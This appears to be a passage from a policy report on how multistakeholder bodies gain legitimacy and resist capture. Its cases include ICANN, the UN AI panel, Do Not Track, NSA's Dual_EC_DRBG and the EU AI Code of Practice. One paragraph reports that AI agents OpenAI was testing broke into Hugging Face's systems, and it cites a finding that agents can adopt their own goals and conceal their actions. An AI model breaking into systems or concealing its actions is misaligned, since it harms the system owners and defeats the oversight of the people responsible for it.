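The most detailed evidence on what people believe comes from ICANN. Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, report two surveys. For the first, between October 2018 and July 2019, their team interviewed 467 insiders: all 30 people who had served on the Board between 2015 and 2018, 132 staff, and 305 members of "the community", ICANN's name for those who take part in making its policies. The team also interviewed 62 informed outsiders, active in Internet governance but not in ICANN's deliberations. The second survey, from October 2017 to August 2019, covered 860 leaders in politics, government, business, civil society, the media and research who did not work on Internet policy. Most came from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Jongen and Scholte left out the general public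 because so few people know ICANN exists.

Both surveys used confidence as a stand-in for legitimacy. Insiders and informed outsiders rated their confidence in ICANN's current workings from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high), with 2 meaning moderate. The Board averaged 3.00, the staff 3.11, the community 2.45 and the informed outsiders 2.18. So confidence was lower among people further from the centre, and even the fairly small gap between the community and the outsiders was statistically significant. The same people also rated other bodies that deal with the Internet:

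| Body | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional registries that allocate Internet addresses | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| IGF | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Respondent's national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Jongen and Scholte point out that confidence in an institution falls as the role of states in it grows. The pattern is clear among insiders but looser among outsiders, who rated the IGF, a United Nations forum, above both ICANN and the regional registries. Both groups rated the IETF highest. This may be because its protocols work and anyone can read the arguments behind them, but the survey did not test this. Balanced membership can't be the reason, because the IETF reserves no seats for anybody and people from a small number of countries write most of its standards.

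The leaders in the second survey used a different scale, from 0 to 3, so their scores are not directly comparable with the insiders'. Their average for ICANN was 1.7, slightly above the midpoint, but 49.7% of them said they did not know or gave no answer. Among those with a view, ICANN ranked fifth of fourteen international institutions, behind the World Health Organization and the United Nations and just ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The two other multistakeholder bodies in the survey scored lower. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, got 1.6, and the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep conflict diamonds off the market, got 1.4.

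This gives little support to the idea that people trust a body because it is open to all sides. The comparison is rough because these institutions do such different work, but if openness had a large effect of its own, the three multistakeholder bodies should have done better against the government-run ones. Jongen and Scholte also describe how ICANN put a good deal of money and effort into promoting itself and its model in the twenty years before it received its score. A new advisory body on AI would start with less recognition and probably a smaller budget.

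### The people who stayed

Participation in ICANN is voluntary, so self-selection makes its insiders' confidence hard to interpret. If a hundred people came to a new body's first meeting and sixty decided it was a waste of time and never returned, a survey of the regulars two years later would show fairly high confidence, even though most of the people who tried the body had rejected it. Nonresponse may add to the problem. About 59% of the community members whom Jongen and Scholte invited did not give an interview, and they may have thought less of ICANN than those who did.

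The table hints at this, since each group had more confidence in the body whose meetings it attended. ICANN's insiders preferred ICANN to the IGF, while the informed outsiders, whom the researchers recruited from regular IGF participants, preferred the IGF.

Jongen and Scholte found slightly more confidence in ICANN among insiders from the Global South than among those from the North. People from sub-Saharan Africa averaged 2.72 and those from East, Southeast and South Asia 2.83, against 2.42 for Europeans. But among leaders with no role in Internet policy, South Africans and Filipinos gave ICANN its lowest scores, 1.29 and 1.27 out of 3, while Americans gave it 1.93. Since 2012 ICANN has spent heavily on helping people from under-represented regions to take part. This support may have won those people over, or the people who accepted it may already have liked ICANN. Russia doesn't fit either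 explanation neatly, because its leaders outside Internet policy gave ICANN a high score (though more than half had no opinion), while the few insiders from Russia and Central Asia had the least confidence of any region.

Researchers can't separate these explanations with a single round of interviews. They would have to question the same people before and after they joined, or invite some people at random and compare them with those not invited. Until somebody does this for a multistakeholder body, the finding that participants trust it is weak evidence that participation creates trust.

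Self-selection is a problem for representation as well as for surveys. ICANN's committee for individual users formally represents several billion people, but Jongen and Scholte note that its participants choose themselves and have few systematic contacts with the wider public.

In 2000 ICANN tried a more direct remedy, inviting Internet users to register online and elect five directors, one for each region of the world. Tens of thousands voted, a tiny share of Internet users. The winners included outspoken critics of ICANN, such as the engineer Karl Auerbach in North America and, in Europe, Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. ICANN abolished the elected seats in its 2002 reforms, and individual users now choose only one director.

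Voters in the ICANN elections were still self-selected, because only people who had heard of ICANN and cared enough to register could vote. But the elections brought in directors whom the existing insiders would probably not have picked. Self-selection would be a worse problem in an election for advisers on frontier AI, since the people whom a model might harm include many who have never used one and are unlikely to register to vote on who advises a regulator.

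### Unequal influence and other reasons for confidence

People who take part in a body may still think that others have too much say in it. Jongen and Scholte's 2022 article analysed what the 467 insiders thought about inequality within ICANN. Large majorities saw substantial differences in influence, above all between countries and between speakers of different languages, and many were troubled by them. Women and people from the Global South tended to see larger inequalities, and to be more troubled by them, than men and people from the Global North.

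Jongen and Scholte found almost no link between perceiving inequality at ICANN and having less confidence in it, except for inequality between countries. The link was missing even among the people who worried most about inequality and those disadvantaged by it. The average confidence scores in the 2021 article fit this result. Government participants averaged 2.58, registries and registrars 2.45, and civil society 2.39, and the differences were not statistically significant. Women averaged 2.48 and men 2.57. White participants, who are the majority at ICANN, had less confidence in it than Black, Asian or Hispanic participants.

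This is partly reassuring for someone designing an advisory body, because influence will never be exactly equal and people seem able to accept a body in which they have less of it than others. But it also means that participants' confidence is a poor guide to fairness. An insider can think that ICANN distributes influence badly, object to this, and still have confidence in the institution. Jongen and Scholte expect that such people will not press very hard for greater equality when it competes with other aims. Self-selection may also play a part, since anyone who found the inequality unacceptable could have left before the interviews.

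According to the 2022 article, insiders generally put accountability and effective problem-solving ahead of equality. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2024) examined how the same 467 people viewed ICANN's purpose, procedures and performance. Many of these views, though not all, were significantly associated with confidence in ICANN. Respondents' personal characteristics and the norms of the society around them also played a part, so even well-drafted rules will not fully determine whether people accept a body.

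The link between confidence in ICANN and problem-solving counts somewhat against Hofmann's view that belief in the model survives disappointing results. But the insiders judged the results themselves. Someone who already trusts ICANN may credit it with solving problems that an outsider would call unsolved, which would produce the link even if actual results had no effect on confidence. A better test would compare confidence with an independent measure, such as how often ICANN met its own deadlines.

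### The United Nations' scientific panel

The UN sought acceptance for its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in a different way, by balancing the membership across regions, disciplines and sexes. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted in August, created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity and represent neither stakeholder groups nor governments. They write one report a year that summarizes existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. Their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it excludes military uses.

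Under the resolution, anyone could apply through an open call. The Secretary-General then drew up a list of 40, giving "due consideration" to the names that states put forward, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel reports more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, and counts 19 women and 21 men among those chosen. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The co-chairs elected by the panel are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and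 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

Membership of the UN Scientific Panel on AI is spread far more evenly across countries than the AI industry is. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them African, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. The panel's first report, *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and finds that companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The difference was intended. A panel that mirrored the industry would leave out most of the world, which will live with models it had no part in building. But the 40 seats have to provide both regional balance and knowledge of frontier models, which are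 separate goals.

#### What states objected to

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

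The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue attached to it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quotes a further reason: "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The delegation also complained that the selection had not been transparent. The panel can only report on research, so it has no authority over AI. Still, the objection shows that including more countries can reduce acceptance of a body as well as increase it. The seats for countries that Washington distrusts gave the United States a reason to reject the panel. The Group of 77, the UN's bloc of developing countries, supported the appointments together with China and spoke of the fair inclusion of developing countries.

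Other governments set their own conditions. According to the United Nations, the European Union said the panel's legitimacy would depend on its scientific excellence and independence. Britain added that the panel should reflect diverse perspectives, and asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. China wanted the panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a core issue. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it believed Russia's nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

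The disagreement about independence goes back to the negotiations. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that his side wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke distinguishes political legitimacy, which governments grant to bodies that respond to their priorities, from scientific credibility, which depends on rigorous methods and freedom to report unwelcome findings. Too much government involvement can damage credibility, but governments may have no use for the findings of a panel that works in isolation.

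Climate scientists manage this tension by letting governments take part at defined points. As Oweke explains, member states of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change decide its rules of procedure, help to define its questions and approve its summaries. The AI panel's resolution contains no rules of procedure because governments could not agree on any, so the panel's members have to write their own. This lets them work quickly, but no government has formally accepted how they reach their conclusions. A government that finds a conclusion inconvenient can therefore object to the method too.

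#### Interests and their disclosure

Everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, though Oweke doubts that it can be, since four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in America. The limit of two members per employer doesn't cap the number from the industry as a whole. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. It doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

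Tucker and colleagues compare other scientific bodies' models for handling declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and in reports, while the climate panel keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish an itemised declaration for each member, partly because the panel itself warns about the concentration of power in the AI industry.

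A similar question arises about the panel's staff. Oweke says that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy interests of its own. That office still coordinates the secretariat. According to the United Nations, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval. Staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel on matters of substance.

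#### The first report and its reception

The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It also reported that no scientific method can guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act on their own, will follow instructions, and that failures to do so are accumulating. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The report also lists questions on which the panel could not draw confident conclusions, including how much AI raises the risk that someone outside a government will deliberately start a pandemic, and whether existing rules for AI work in practice.

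The note that no member endorses every point may have helped 40 people from 37 countries agree on a text in three months. But a regulator that wants to act on a particular finding can't tell from the note whether all 40 members supported it or only 25. A wide membership gives a finding the most authority when readers can see that people with opposed interests or views all accepted it.

Regional balance did not settle the argument about priorities either. Tucker and colleagues ask why the report gives much more prominence to frontier models and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms and inequalities that existing systems produce. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, though they do not question those members' integrity. They argue that unless the panel explains how it ranked its topics, readers can't know whether the emphasis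 reflects the evidence or the panel's composition. A frontier AI regulator might be content with the emphasis, since catastrophic risk is its main concern, but groups that care about other harms would have a reason to think the advice reflects other people's priorities.

The panel's next publication was about a single company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 21 September, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the incident. The panel concluded that OpenAI and others could take little comfort from having stopped the attack, because current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline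 Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

The brief was critical of OpenAI, so it does not obviously reflect donors' influence. But the allegation can reduce people's confidence in the text even if it is wrong about it. If members had publicly declared their interests, readers could have checked who had which ties, and the panel could have shown who had stepped aside under its rules.

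No one has surveyed what people think of the panel, as Jongen and Scholte did for ICANN. The panel's report went to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) says the meeting drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, but attendance figures do not show whether participants accepted the report. A stronger test could come in 2027, if the General Assembly decides whether to continue the panel's mandate.

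### Whose acceptance a regulator needs

A frontier AI regulator needs its advisers to avoid rejection by the people who could stop it from getting good advice or acting on it, but it doesn't need everyone to believe in them. The people who could block it would be persuaded by different things.

Developers' acceptance of the advisers matters most where the regulator cannot legally compel them to cooperate. The European Commission can demand information whether or not a company respects its advisers. Testing bodies in Britain and the United States get access to models largely by agreement, so a developer that thought the advisers hostile or incompetent could become less cooperative. Giving developers seats might keep them engaged, but ICANN offers little evidence that it would make them trust the advisory body more. Registries and registrars have seats and great influence at ICANN, and their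 confidence in it was about average.

Ministers and legislators can overrule a regulator, cut its budget or abolish it. They could object to a national body much as the United States objected to the UN panel, although the objection would apply less because a national body raises no question of sovereignty. They may still see a large and varied membership as a collection of lobbies with views on matters that politicians consider their own to decide. Limiting the body's remit to what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold would give them less to object to.

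There are few independent specialists, but journalists and judges turn to them when a decision is disputed. The complaints of Tucker and colleagues suggest that these specialists want to know how the panel weighed its evidence, how it chose its topics, what counts as consensus and what happened to minority views. The panel could answer these questions fairly easily by publishing its method and signed dissents, but not by adding seats.

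The wider public is the hardest audience to reach by giving groups seats on a committee. If half of a sample of national leaders had no opinion of ICANN after two decades, few citizens will ever have one about a committee that advises an AI regulator. They are more likely to hear of it after an accident or a scandal, and then from organisations they already trust. Civil society groups could be among those organisations, but they may not endorse the committee even if they take part. Among ICANN's insiders, civil society tied for the lowest confidence in ICANN of any sector, and among the general leaders it had the lowest. Jongen and Scholte see this as fitting its role as a watchdog. A regulator should give these groups access because they may notice harms or weak arguments that others miss, and should expect them to keep criticising.

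Companies and campaigners can be heard regularly without everyone sitting on the same body. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that the UN's experts keep two standing councils, one for industry and one for civil society, and that each working group could include up to three specialists with ties to industry. The experts would still write the findings. The surveys of ICANN did not ask about this kind of arrangement, so they can't show whether people would accept it as readily as having a seat of their own.

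The UN could gauge acceptance of its panel's reports by asking the more than 2,500 people who applied to the panel and were not selected. They know the subject and wanted to take part, but they have no stake in defending the result. If most of them thought well of the reports, that would be better evidence of acceptance than the opinions of the panel's own members.

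## Whether companies or governments steer the outcome

A body can satisfy most of its participants and still serve one of them far better than the rest. A seat alone does not prove capture, so it helps to ask who funds the body and who pays for its participants' time. It also helps to ask who writes the first draft, since everyone else then has to argue for changes, and who can block a text. If any participant can block an agreement, the process favours whoever is most content without one. Money, drafting and vetoes show only that a party had the opportunity to capture a body. Showing that it did so requires outcomes that repeatedly serve its interest against the body's stated purpose.

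Outcomes can also mislead about who influenced a decision. A decision that pleases a company may still be correct, and a body may make a bad decision because it suits its own staff, without any lobbying. Emails and minutes from the time are the best way to tell whether outside pressure affected the decision, particularly if they show when people made up their minds.

### The .org price caps

Until 2019, ICANN's contracts with the registries for .org, .info and .biz capped wholesale price increases at 10% a year. When the contracts came up for renewal, ICANN's staff negotiated new ones without the cap. ICANN asked for public comments in March 2019 and received more than 3,000 on .org alone. By one count, about six were in favour. National Public Radio, the YMCA and several other nonprofits wrote that they depended on .org's reputation and on predictable fees, and that the change looked like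 "conformity for its own sake". ICANN signed the new contracts on 30 June.

The number of comments exaggerates how many people had thought about the question, because most comments appear to have come from a template posted online by a trade group, the Internet Commerce Association. Namecheap, the registrar that challenged the decision, also had money at stake, since registrars buy names from registries at the wholesale price. The dispute was partly between two sets of companies, with nonprofits on the buyers' side.

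Namecheap first asked the Board to reconsider, and the Board refused. It then turned to ICANN's Independent Review Process, which is open to anyone materially affected by an alleged breach of ICANN's articles or bylaws. In this case, each side chose one arbitrator, and those two agreed on a chair. The case took almost three years, and ICANN had to pay about $856,000 in fees and administrative costs regardless of the result. Each side paid its own lawyers.

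#### What the panel found

The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022) found that ICANN's staff had summarised the main objections in some detail but failed to answer them. Commenters had argued, for example, that companies paid millions of dollars for some of the newer domains, while the .org registry was managing a domain it had never bought. They also said that an established charity can't easily change its web address when the price goes up. ICANN's explanation after the comments was almost word for word the one it had published before them.

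ICANN also used expert advice poorly. When the Board rejected Namecheap's request for reconsideration, it said that staff had considered a 2009 analysis by the economist Dennis Carlton. But Carlton had studied the new domains that ICANN was about to introduce, not the existing ones. He thought the new domains did not need price caps partly because the caps on existing domains would hold prices down, and he told a critic that there was no basis for fearing that those caps would be removed. Ten years later, ICANN cited his work to support removing them. Carlton drafted another report in 2019, but only ICANN's legal department and one executive saw it, and the Board did not know it existed.

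The most damaging evidence is a message that Russell Weinstein, who led the negotiations for ICANN, sent to the registry for .biz on 12 February 2019, more than a month before ICANN opened the comment period for .org on 18 March. He wrote that, after a private Board workshop in January, staff had received the "all clear" to leave out the caps. Nobody kept minutes of the workshop. Another employee suggested a simpler wording for the public notice because a careful explanation "makes it stand out". Staff could still have changed their minds after reading the comments, but these exchanges suggest that they didn't expect to.

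ICANN withheld nearly all its other internal documents as privileged communications with lawyers. Weinstein testified that he made sure to include lawyers on the emails that summarised his negotiations. The panel thought ICANN was overusing this privilege but declined to rule on whether ICANN must keep a record that outsiders can read. It concluded that ICANN had broken its commitment to openness. It also concluded that removing the caps was a policy decision for the Board to make at a formal meeting, with notice and published minutes.

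#### ICANN's side

The panel did not find that ICANN should have kept the price caps, or that .org had enough market power to need a cap. It said a formal Board decision might well have had the same result, and it did not question ICANN's good faith. It also rejected Namecheap's claim of discrimination. ICANN had been moving older domains to its standard contract for several years, and more than 1,200 newer domains already used that contract, which has no cap. The cap on .net remained because its registry, Verisign, declined to switch contracts.

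ICANN argued that competition from the new domains had made price controls unnecessary. The standard contract also gives customers some protection by letting them renew for up to ten years at the old price before an increase takes effect. Carlton, testifying for ICANN, pointed out that the .org registry is a nonprofit that had promised not to raise prices unreasonably. He conceded that .org's costs had fallen while its price stayed the same, and that he would have lowered the price if he had been regulating it based on cost.

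Under the bylaws, a review panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules but can only recommend a remedy. The panel recommended that the Board consider commissioning a study of market power, answer the public's main concerns and, if it decided that price caps were in the public interest, try to negotiate them back into the contracts. In its announcement of the ruling, quoted by Domain Name Wire, ICANN conceded violations "in a few ways" and pointed out that the panel had not ordered anything. Namecheap (2023) complained to the Board that the announcement was one-sided and made the recommendations sound optional.

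ICANN then commissioned an economist, Gregory Leonard of Charles River Associates. He concluded in February 2024 that four years without price caps had shown that neither .org nor .info had substantial and lasting market power. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* reports that a Board committee sent him Namecheap's criticisms for a supplementary report, and then recommended leaving the contracts alone. BTW Media reports that the Board agreed in a resolution on 10 November 2024. ICANN had by then followed much of the procedure it had skipped, but five years late and with the contracts already in force.

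Namecheap tried twice more, but it lost a lawsuit in Los Angeles in July 2025 and withdrew a second request for independent review that November, reserving the right to file again. *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026) brought these events to light in early 2026 and also compares prices. The .org registry has not raised its price since the cap ended, while the for-profit registry for .info has raised its price from $10.84 to $19. The old cap would have allowed that increase in total, because six annual rises of 10% would have brought the price to $19.20.

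#### Capture or convenience

ICANN gave the registries a new freedom over almost unanimous public objection, which is consistent with capture by the registries. But the evidence of motive points more towards ICANN's staff, who preferred one standard contract for everybody. In Domain Name Wire's view, staff had decided in advance because ICANN did not want to be a price regulator. If the registries had been steering ICANN, they would probably also have exploited the result faster, although the publicity and the lawsuits may have restrained them.

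The case is stronger evidence that a consultation can serve as cover for a decision. Anyone could comment, thousands did, and staff published a summary of the comments, but the process didn't require anyone to reconsider. A regulator's advisory process could fail in the same way without any company lobbying for it, if officials had already decided and wanted the file to look complete.

ICANN's open process had worked better on the same question a decade earlier. In 2005 ICANN signed a .net contract that would end price controls after 18 months. After strong opposition, it reopened the contract and imposed a 10% cap on annual price increases. In 2006 it proposed to remove the caps on .org, .info and .biz. More than 1,000 people sent over 2,000 comments, many of them hostile, and the Board told staff to renegotiate. In December the Board approved new contracts that included caps.

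Far fewer people objected in 2006 than in 2019, yet they won. One difference is that the Board made the 2006 decision itself. Another is that opponents of the .com and .net contracts had filed a federal antitrust suit against ICANN and Verisign in November 2005, so ignoring objections about prices was legally risky. By 2019 ICANN could also point to the new domains as competition. The 2006 reversal shows that open comment can defeat a proposal that favours powerful companies, but comments alone may not have been enough.

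### The sale that ICANN refused

Less than five months after the price caps ended, the Internet Society, a nonprofit, announced that it would sell the .org registry to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital. The Internet Society would get an endowment of about $1 billion. The registry, which it had set up in 2002 to serve noncommercial users, would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos, and his role added to critics' suspicions.

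ICANN could stop the sale because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, though ICANN could not withhold it unreasonably. Objections started arriving within two days of the announcement. The Board held a public forum, sent the registry three rounds of questions and published as much of the answers as the registry would allow. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) records about 30 staff briefings before the Board refused consent on 30 April 2020.

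To meet the objections, Ethos and the registry had offered to limit price increases until June 2027, which would have restored a kind of cap, and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and users' data. The Board was not persuaded, because the registry's directors would have had to approve the council's members. It warned that the council "could become captured by or beholden to" the new owners. It also doubted that the registry could safely carry the debt, noted that Ethos had never run a registry, and complained that it had not learned exactly who the investors were.

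California's attorney general supervises the state's nonprofits, including ICANN. He began asking ICANN for information in January. On 15 April he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and that he would do whatever was necessary to protect nonprofits. The next day ICANN and the registry postponed the decision deadline from 20 April to 4 May. The Board refused approval two weeks after the letter.

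The Board said that it took the letter seriously but that the letter did not determine the outcome on its own. This may be true, since the Board's objections to the debt and to the council make sense without any threat, and it had been pressing for information since December. But nobody outside the Board can know how it would have voted if the attorney general had stayed silent. In 2019 the Board allowed the price caps to be removed despite thousands of objections. In 2020 it faced similar objections, along with a state official who could take ICANN to court. The sale was also harder to reverse than a contract term, so the Board would have had reason to be more careful even without the letter.

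The opposition and the attorney general probably reinforced each other. He cited the many organisations and politicians who opposed the sale in support of his position, and nobody but the parties and their advisers had said much in its favour. The process produced public objections and a documented set of risks, which someone with legal power could then use. This is more encouraging for an advisory body that publishes its advice than for one that reports in private, because courts, legislators and other agencies can act on public advice even if the regulator would rather not.

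### Walking out and waiting it out

Outside ICANN, advertisers and technology companies have shown that they can prevent a result without controlling the process. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium set up a working group on Do Not Track, a browser signal that tells websites the user does not want to be tracked. The group grew to more than 100 people from browser makers, advertising companies, universities and privacy organisations. The signal is easy to build, but the group had to agree on what a website must do when it receives one. Privacy advocates wanted sites to stop collecting most data about the user's browsing. Advertisers wanted sites mainly to stop using the data to target ads, while still collecting it for several other purposes.

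In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' text as the basis for further work. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and a leading advocate of the signal, resigned that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main representative, left in September. The group went on to publish specifications, but hardly any websites honoured the signal, and the consortium closed the group in January 2019 for lack of adoption.

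The chairs ruled against the advertisers, who didn't control the drafting. But the standard was voluntary, so companies that track people could make it useless by ignoring it, and the group had no power to stop them. California law now requires many businesses to honour a similar signal, called Global Privacy Control. In 2022 the state's attorney general reached a $1.2 million settlement with the retailer Sephora over violations that included ignoring that signal.

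The US Commerce Department had a similar experience with facial recognition. In February 2014 one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, invited companies and privacy groups to write a code of conduct for commercial use of the technology. After sixteen months, nine privacy and consumer organisations walked out, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They could not get companies to agree even that people should be able to walk down a public street without a business they have never heard of identifying them by name. The remaining participants finished their recommendations in 2016, which did not require consent.

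The companies could wait because no federal law restricted facial recognition. If the talks failed, they could carry on as before outside the few states, such as Illinois and Texas, that had their own laws. The privacy groups had no comparable fallback, and staying would have meant lending their names to a code they thought worthless. By leaving, they at least made the disagreement public.

Both groups were trying to agree on rules, but an advisory body for AI does not have to reach agreement. It can tell the regulator that its members disagree and explain why, so it can give advice without every company's consent. Requiring consensus would give developers the same advantage the advertisers had, because a developer that wants to release a model usually benefits when advice against the release is delayed.

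#### A government agency in the drafting room

Governments, like companies, can have an interest in bad standards. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. One of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. NIST regularly relied on the NSA's cryptographers and had to consult the NSA by law.

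The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the NSA supplied. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point *s*Q, and takes its next secret number from the horizontal coordinate of *s*P. Normally nobody can work out *s*P from *s*Q. But someone who chose the points so as to know a number *d* for which P = *d*Q could take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, and recover *s*Q. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*P, which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output. That person could then break encryption that relied on the generator, while it remained secure against everybody else.

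Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They accused no one and could not tell whether the NSA knew *d*. NIST kept the method in the standard. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had worked to get its own version of the standard adopted and had become its "sole editor". NIST then advised people to stop using the method and removed it from the standard the following year. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

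No one has publicly proved that the NSA held the key. Still, this is the clearest case of capture among these examples, because the agency wrote the text, supplied the suspicious constants and stood to gain from a weakness that defeated the standard's purpose. NIST's openness helped because anyone could read the specification, and two outsiders found the flaw within about a year. But nobody with authority over the standard acted on their finding for six years.

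Advisers on frontier AI could face a similar conflict. Intelligence agencies know a good deal about cyberattacks and weapons, so a regulator will want their help, but the agencies may also want to use the capabilities the regulator is trying to limit. A conflict-of-interest rule that covers only companies would not address this.

### The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice is the closest thing so far to a multistakeholder process for a frontier AI regulator. The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code spells out how developers can meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

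The Commission's AI Office opened the process in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups. Thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures to reduce risk. This arrangement addresses a common source of capture, since no developer wrote the first draft. It also differs from the European committees that write technical standards for AI, where most members are company employees or consultants.

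All participants could comment on drafts and attend working group meetings, but the AI Office also invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two organisations that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access, while civil society groups were limited to written comments and crowded online meetings in which they could say little. The Commission said that the chairs needed to hear directly from providers because they were the main addressees of the code, and that other participants would receive minutes of the workshops.

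The Commission had a fair reason for holding such workshops, because only the developers could say whether a proposed test was feasible, and they held much of the relevant evidence. But minutes are a weak substitute for attending, because a participant who reads them afterwards can't challenge a claim before it has influenced the chairs. The Commission could easily have invited one or two outside specialists to each workshop.

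#### What changed between drafts

The third draft, in March 2025, contained the change that caused the most anger. Earlier drafts would have required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved this risk, along with other threats to fundamental rights, to a list that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this departed from what they had agreed, and Reporters Without Borders left the process.

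The Commission published the final code in July 2025, about two months late. The code names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This requirement restored part of what the third draft had removed. Industry groups had less success in opposing compulsory external evaluation. The final text still requires it for the most advanced models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

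These changes do not clearly serve a single party's interest. A shorter list of compulsory risks means less work for developers, but it also suits researchers who think catastrophic risks deserve most of the attention, some of whom chaired the working groups. Or the chairs may have thought that methods for measuring discrimination by a general-purpose model were not ready. An outsider would need a record of who asked for each change and why the chairs agreed to tell these explanations apart, and the published drafts provide only part of that record.

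Governments pressed for changes too. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. The Commission still went ahead with the code.

#### Who signed

The Commission published the first list of signatories to the code in August 2025. It had about two dozen companies on it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

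Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the code required something that at least one developer did not want to give. The other companies' signatures are harder to interpret. Companies may have signed because the text was reasonable, because they had already shaped it to suit themselves, or because they would otherwise have had to negotiate with the AI Office on their own. The last reason matters for the comparison with Do Not Track, because developers that refused to sign the code were still bound by the Act, whereas the advertisers faced no such law when they left.

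Still, the Commission needed companies to sign the code for it to look like a success, and the companies knew it. Advice to a regulator doesn't need signatures, so if the thirteen experts had only advised on which risks developers should assess, developers would have gained much less influence over the experts by threatening not to take part.

### Paying for a seat

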